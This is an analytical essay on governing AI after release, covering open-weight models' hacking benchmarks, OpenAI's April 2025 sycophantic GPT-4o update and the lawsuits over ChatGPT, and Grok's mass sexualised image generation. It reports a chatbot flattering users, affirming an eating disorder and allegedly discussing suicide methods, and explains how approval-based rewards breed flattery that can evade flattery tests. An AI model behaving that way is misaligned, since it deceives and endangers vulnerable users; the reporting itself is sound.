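Judging a release by the risk it adds is reasonable for a single decision. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects hardly anyone. It also deprives honest users of benefits such as keeping their data on their own machines, adapting the model to their work and studying how it behaves.

This argument becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a test of a dangerous skill than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points without anyone having decided that such a rise was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small increases could reach a high or critical level.

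Open models have since become much better at hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best ones it had tested performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. That month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to become public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

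That network had no active defenders and was not one OpenAI had used, so the results only roughly measure progress since gpt-oss. Kimi K3 was also well behind the best closed models. In the other test, which covered 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading closed models did so for about 20. Even so, open models have clearly become more capable since gpt-oss. The results do not show that gpt-oss caused the improvement, and the companies behind the later models would probably have trained them anyway. But a developer who only has to match existing open models can now publish a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

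In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He was responding to GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

Similar reasoning now affects what people expect of closed models. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test that their company, Scale AI, ran on six models with 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44% of the prompts, while every leading closed model stayed under 16%. Scale, which sells red-teaming, argues that a closed model protects no one by refusing a basic security question, because an attacker will turn to a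 more permissive model. This argument is fair for harmless questions, but applied more widely, it would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

### Removing the hacking material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce its model's ability to find and exploit software flaws before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had seen this ability improve steadily during training and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

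The company then measured the effect with an in-house test. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the scores of the predecessor and a rival open model.

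| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the hacking material | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Removing the hacking material from the new training doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The new training raised the score by 57 points with the hacking material and by 48 without it, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The rest probably came from general programming ability, since breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it.

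OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. It roughly halved the biology-related material in gpt-oss's early training and compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model whose training data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests. Both developers learned how little the removal had achieved only by testing their models. If Moonshot had announced the removal without the scores, customers and governments might have thought the model much safer than it was.

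Moonshot's comparison shows what the released model can do, whereas OpenAI tried to find out what other people could turn its model into. The two figures for K3.1 Pro don't show how cheaply someone could train the missing skill back in, though the 90.5% version, for which Moonshot left the material in, gives some idea of what they might achieve. OpenAI's method gave a better estimate of the worst case, but it did not make the published model less capable.

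Moonshot also used a version of the argument from added risk. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company adds that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that seldom get attention. According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

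This standard is easier to meet than a comparison with other open models. An open model is more useful to an attacker than an equally skilled closed one, because an attacker using the closed model has to get past its refusals and its developer's monitoring. On Moonshot's own test, the removal did at least bring K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to slightly below it.

In December, AISI published independent results. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June, a level no open model had reached before. The result is consistent with Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind closed models. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the hacking ability available to anyone had risen. If a developer promises only to stay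 behind the closed models, its releases will keep raising that ability as the closed models improve.

### What later training can add

OpenAI also assumed that later attackers would not do much better than its own researchers. This was sensible in August 2025, when few criminals could have matched the company's methods or a seven-figure computing budget. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. But they acknowledge that their training material was limited and their tools fairly simple, so they may have underestimated what was possible.

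Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a reason to doubt the assumption. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more training across hundreds of kinds of task. It launched about three months after K3 and scored 81% on hacking, up from 33.3%, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra training specifically in hacking and seen little benefit. Its researchers had also found that the model failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Broad training like Moonshot's might correct those weaknesses.

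Moonshot is an AI developer working on a model more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss, so its success does not prove that criminals could do the same with OpenAI's model. But criminals might not have to do the work themselves. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains an open model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI told the reviewers that this case was outside the scope of the test.

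Repeated attempts have also become cheap. AISI calculated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with two closed models from Anthropic. At $1.19 each, 367 attempts would cost less than $450. OpenAI had associated that many attempts with well-resourced attackers.

Boeing's result is still useful in 2026 because the forces on an airliner's wing have changed little since 1995. OpenAI's result becomes less reliable as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, while copies of gpt-oss remain in circulation. OpenAI could repeat the retraining every year with newer methods, and defenders would learn of any worse result, but the company could no longer withdraw the model.

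## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI can replace a faulty version of ChatGPT for everyone at once, which it can't do with gpt-oss. It had to do so in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company is unusually frank there about the checks it ran and why it went ahead with the release, so outsiders can see how the fault got through.

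### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI gives these dates:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began sending the update to users, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching usage and feedback, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage.
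- On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Friday 2 May, it published the longer of its two explanations.

Users had noticed the change quickly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they welcomed hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote the affirmations they requested to celebrate this.

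This remedy was faster than most. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many of them within days, and OpenAI could not take back the advice ChatGPT had already given. Users also had no warning, since OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it.

### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, as it did with GPT-4. Several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The result of the training depends on how much weight each signal has.

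The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An example with invented numbers shows what such a signal can do. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

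Honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

Flattering answer: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer scores higher when *w* is 0.2, by 0.72 to 0.58, but the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is 0.5, by 0.70 to 0.60. The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.375. Above that value, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has asked for it and the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

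OpenAI has not published its real weights. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The changes also involved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which made flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally does. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Vallor recommends the pre-mortem to catch combinations like this.

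People also press the thumbs-up button too early to know whether the advice was good. They can tell at once if an answer is pleasant, but may need months to learn whether they should have left their job. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The buttons cannot be the only cause, since models flattered people before this update. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that all five AI assistants they tested consistently flattered users. Human raters, and the models trained to imitate them, sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

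### The checks it passed

OpenAI usually reviews an update in several ways. Automated tests measure the model's performance on fixed sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and ordinary chat. Safety tests mostly examine what a malicious user could get the model to do, but they also cover its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Internal experts spend time talking to the model, which staff call a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version.

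OpenAI also uses internal and external red teams, but only for its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product. It does not mention red-teaming in its account of this update, which was a routine revision of a year-old model.

The automated results generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the update based on the user data, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

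### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI had mentioned the problem of flattery in the GPT-4 system card two years before the update, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and others at the company were researching emotional reliance on chatbots. Yet OpenAI did not require updates to pass a test for flattery before release. The Collingridge dilemma does not excuse this, because the company knew of the harm while the model was still easy to change.

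The safety tests were also designed around users who try to get forbidden instructions out of the model, so they were much less likely to catch a model that harmed well-meaning people by agreeing with them. The DEF CON contest's organisers had already reported that models tended to agree with users who were wrong.

The expert testers sensed a problem but had no power to stop the release. Their warning was vague, since some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly identified the fault as flattery. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar concerns about updates that turn out to be harmless. If this happens a lot, ignoring them in April was less careless than it now looks. Still, the company could have spent a few more days finding out what was bothering them, and it mentions no deadline that would have prevented this.

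A deeper flaw in the trial with users was that it partly repeated the mistake in the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up and then judged it partly by whether it got one, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on that part of the trial.

Myra Cheng and colleagues later ran experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Their paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which first appeared in 2025, reports that people who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again, so the flattering model would have counted as a success in an A/B test of the kind OpenAI ran.

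### What OpenAI promised, and later measurements

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process. It also said it would treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user data looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight, announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. Its first explanation had also included plans to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities.

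The promise to block launches is the most valuable of these, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. The volunteers may help less, because people who sign up to try a new chatbot early could well enjoy flattery as much as the people in the A/B test did.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reports less flattery than in GPT-4o. On a test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering 0.040. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among subscribers. However, OpenAI also used a flattery score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the system card's test has some of the weakness of the April trial. A model can learn to avoid what the scoring system recognises as flattery and still flatter people in other ways.

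OpenAI began publishing results on emotional dependence two months later. On a set of difficult conversations, a revised GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version it had released in August. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It also estimated that 0.15% of users, then over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week.

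Independent evidence about the industry as a whole is less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Developers may also lose customers by correcting the problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many people objected that it brought the old model back for subscribers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

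### Raine v. OpenAI

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they connect with ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these suits on 26 August 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a suicide note.

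Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents blame the design of GPT-4o more generally, including its memory, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with him. They quote OpenAI's first explanation of the April update as an admission that the model flattered people. The quotation is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI was describing a version that Adam never used.

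The Raines allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 2024 to get ahead of Google and, citing press reports, that it compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

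The complaint also uses the GPT-5 system card to criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The model had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but scored 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI had therefore been testing a safer kind of use than the real one. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so length might not explain the whole drop, but the criticism is a good one because people who depend on a chatbot have long conversations with it, and single-message tests cannot measure how it behaves in them.

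OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

### The cases that followed

Lawyers filed seven more suits in California on 6 November 2025, for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". The alleged warnings concerned the original launch in May 2024, not the April 2025 update, which some testers thought felt off. In the cases where the user survived, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused or worsened delusions.

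A memorandum from the plaintiffs' lawyers, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), states that all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. That period includes the few days of the update, but the memorandum does not attribute any particular death or injury to the update. Chatbots had already been reinforcing people's delusions for some time before the update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from May 2025, argues that the update made this much worse but did not start it.

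The plaintiffs rely mainly on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. According to the Raine complaint, a design is defective under California law if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The plaintiffs still have to show that the defect was a substantial cause of the harm, and OpenAI's defence in the Raine case focuses on this point. Causation is hard to determine when someone was ill or in distress before they used the product.

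In February 2026, a judge agreed to bring 12 cases together to avoid repeating the same preparation for each. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen cases by late July and reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Microsoft is now a defendant too. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

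By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The families' claims are still allegations, and Swift thinks the litigation could last for years.

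A separate case, over a murder-suicide, is in federal court. OpenAI argued that it overlapped too much with a state court case, but Judge Richard Seeborg allowed it to continue, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported. He decided only that the two cases could run at the same time and did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe, particularly for children. The states treat flattery as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's account of the April update suggests instead that the company rewarded responses that users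 approved of and misjudged the result. But that account covers only one update and comes from the defendant. The courts can require OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which should be better evidence of what it intended.

In one of several earlier cases, a mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 over her son's suicide. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

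### Laws on companion chatbots

Before most of these cases began, New York and California had passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

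California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It too requires a procedure for conversations about suicide, which the company must publish. If the company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot has to suggest a break every three hours, and the company must take reasonable measures to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

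These rules address some of the failures the families allege. But a referral to a crisis service may not be enough, since OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The laws also depend on a company recognising that a conversation has become dangerous, but a flattering model can do harm in conversations that never mention suicide, by encouraging a delusion or a reckless decision. Neither law requires a company to test for flattery before release, and a chatbot as flattering as the April update could comply with both.

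## Sexual deepfakes: remedies after release

Sexual deepfakes, the subject of Beard's complaint in 2019, are probably the longest-running case of remedial governance in AI. Platforms, courts, regulators and legislatures have all responded, mostly years after the software appeared. No single company controls the software that makes deepfakes, so nobody can withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. Nor can anyone recall a picture that strangers have saved.

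### From face-swaps to "nudify" services

In late 2017, the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting film stars' faces on the performers in pornographic videos. Twitter, Pornhub, the clip-sharing site Gfycat and other platforms soon began removing such videos, which Beard called "laudably fast", but they could remove them only from their own sites. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that a forum named Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The forum closed in 2025, more than seven years after Motherboard's first report.

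The DeepNude app of 2019 made the process much easier. It took a photograph of a clothed woman and produced a realistic guess at how she would look naked. The app was already on sale when Motherboard reported on it that June. Its creator withdrew it about a day later, but people who had already downloaded it still had working copies. Beard wrote that the creator "cancelled the launch" for fear that people would misuse the app, but this is wrong about the timing, and it makes DeepNude look like a rare case of a creator reconsidering before release.

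Websites and apps that do the same thing, known as "nudify" services, have since multiplied. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found deepfake pornography linked to 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

Some of the evidence behind that headline figure is weak. The search found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight members, all women. Another 22 had a page on a "gateway" site, which puts a link to a nudify tool beside the person's biography or official portrait. Many of the other results were traces in search engines, some of which may never have led to an image. The gateway pages still show a weakness in any remedy based on removal, because they let visitors make an image on demand, and the victim may have nothing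 to report until somebody has made one.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. TechSpot reported that xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025.

In late December, users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

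Two teams estimated how many of these images were sexual:

- Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one that picked out pictures of women and one that judged whether a picture was sexual. They checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million over the nine days.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised images of men, women or children. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, that gives about three million.

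The CCDH's number is higher partly because it included men and children. It also included anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the centre did not look at the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. So neither number measures how many real people were undressed against their will. But both leave out pictures people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

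The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Chance variation alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. A picture of a child in swimwear can be sexualised without being illegal, so the evidence does not support treating 23,000 as a minimum count of illegal abuse images, as some later writers do. But Grok certainly produced abusive pictures of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, reported that people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

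### What is known of testing before release

Little is publicly known about how xAI tested Grok's image editing before release, and the available evidence is indirect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report on internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

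X also had a legal duty to look for risks in advance, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has produced three annual reports under this law, and none mentions Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it. In one of the reports, X did consider child abuse imagery and classed its spread as a "low risk item", with controls that X judged to be working.

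People suing xAI allege that it failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". It is not clear from the public record whether the company tested the feature and released it anyway, or never tested it for this use. If it left out this use, the riskiest part of the product, any review it did would have been little better than none.

### How long the remedies took

The main remedies came at these intervals:

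| Remedy | Delay | Whom it reached | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms remove face-swapped videos, early 2018 | Weeks or months after the first reports | Visitors to those platforms | Copies on other sites |
| San Francisco sues nudify websites, August 2024 | Five years after DeepNude | Operators the city could identify | Pictures customers had already made |
| US Take It Down Act makes publication a crime, May 2025 | Over seven years after the first reports | People who publish intimate images without consent | Earlier publication |
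| X restricts Grok, January 2026 | 8 and 14 days after the surge began | Users of Grok's public account | Millions of images already posted |
| UK Crime and Policing Act becomes law, April 2026 | Four months after the surge | Makers and suppliers of abusive tools | Copies of tools held abroad |
| US removal duties begin, May 2026 | Four and a half months after the surge | Platforms where users post | Copies that people had saved |
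| EU ban on nudify systems begins, December 2026 | Eleven months after the surge | Companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU | Pictures already in circulation |

X's own restrictions were the fastest remedy for the Grok images, but they had large gaps. On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could continue generating them. On 14 January, X said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The standalone app reportedly continued to undress people after that date, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

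Lawsuits can restrict access to smaller services. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify websites, and several of the sites went offline or blocked visitors from California. But a site can remain in search results after it closes. Shultz and colleagues found that search engines still listed pages naming 26 members of the European Parliament on domains that no longer existed, in some cases because authorities had seized them. They want search engines to remove all results for a domain once it no longer exists.

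### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act is the main American law on intimate images published without consent, and covers both real photographs and AI fakes. The criminal ban on publishing them took effect as soon as the law passed in May 2025, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* to its members in the adult industry. Platforms had another year to prepare for their duties under the law.

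Since 19 May 2026, a platform must give people a clear way to request the removal of an intimate image. It must take down the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation and says the duties cover websites, apps and other services where users post their own material. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. It has opened a complaints website and sent warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. The agency said in May that it was investigating violations, but it does not seem to have announced a penalty yet.

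The law is an improvement for someone who finds a single fake on a mainstream site, because they no longer have to rely on the platform's goodwill. The EU's rules, by contrast, still set no fixed deadline for removal. But the victim has to find and report the image, then wait two days before complaining to the FTC, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Grok could make more than half a million sexualised images in two days at the rate the CCDH estimated, about 190 a minute.

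The criminal ban was already in force when the Grok images appeared, and it did not prevent them. One difficulty is that users asked for the pictures but Grok's account posted them. X held users responsible, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Act also defines an intimate image mainly by nudity or sexual acts, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures, however humiliating they were.

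### Investigations, blocks and lawsuits

Governments reacted to the Grok images within days. France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were all investigating by early January, according to TechSpot. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access within weeks after the company promised better safeguards. A block takes effect immediately, but only inside one country, and it also cuts off everyone who was using the chatbot harmlessly.

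The investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case. The European Commission has not decided its case under the Digital Services Act either. Vergnolle sees this as a test of the whole law, because if regulators cannot get results on child abuse imagery, they will find it even harder with disinformation or addictive design.

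Some users have faced consequences sooner. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, who write for the technology site Techdirt, report that police have arrested several people for making child abuse imagery with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them. Arrests may deter others, but victims still can't find out from them how many people kept a copy. By July 2026, xAI was suing one of its users, and a number of people were suing xAI over the same kind of images.

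### New offences

Legislators have also targeted the tools that make these images. The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026 and creates an offence covering nudification tools, according to Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act also criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI system designed to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years.

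The second offence fills a gap in UK law, under which the images were already illegal but the specially trained models used to make them were not. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, offenders take ordinary AI models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

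It is less clear when the offence takes effect. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave 29 June 2026 as the date for the whole Act. But in August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the sections on image generators as not in force. The government says the offence is not aimed at general AI developers whose products other people misuse, so it would not have applied to a company in xAI's position.

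The EU's new ban does cover such companies. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to sell an AI system in the EU for making child abuse imagery or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and the Council, which represents the member states, first added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban was adopted quickly for EU legislation, and the Grok images are the most likely reason.

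Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act. Her objection is reasonable in the case of X, which already had a duty to assess its risks. But the Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues found that most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often based outside Europe. A new ban legally covers these sites, but a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous operator abroad. Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties for the businesses that these sites depend on, including app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

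It is also hard to ban only abusive tools, because software that can make harmless edits to a photograph can often make abusive ones too. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to have the law struck down. Masnick, who has no sympathy for xAI or the apps, thinks the law is so broad that it plainly violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

### When testing is itself a crime

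Where a rule requires reasonable safety measures, developers need a way to check whether their measures work. For child abuse imagery, checking has been legally dangerous, because the obvious test is to ask a model for an illegal image, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has made one. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) accepts that the law blocked companies from testing models this way or exposed them to serious legal risk, and that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

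In November 2025, the government proposed to let approved organisations do such tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It has several stages:

1. The Act gives ministers the power to create a legal defence for authorised testers.
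2. Ministers write regulations that set out how the scheme works, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them.
3. A minister authorises particular organisations, and can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission.
4. An authorised tester who creates or keeps illegal material during a permitted test can then rely on the defence.

Only the first stage is complete. Parliament approved the power to make regulations in April 2026, but none seem to have been made by early December, so nobody can yet use the defence. The delay is partly justified, because authorised testers would be handling some of the worst material there is, and a careless one could leak it. The government could still make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by a fine.

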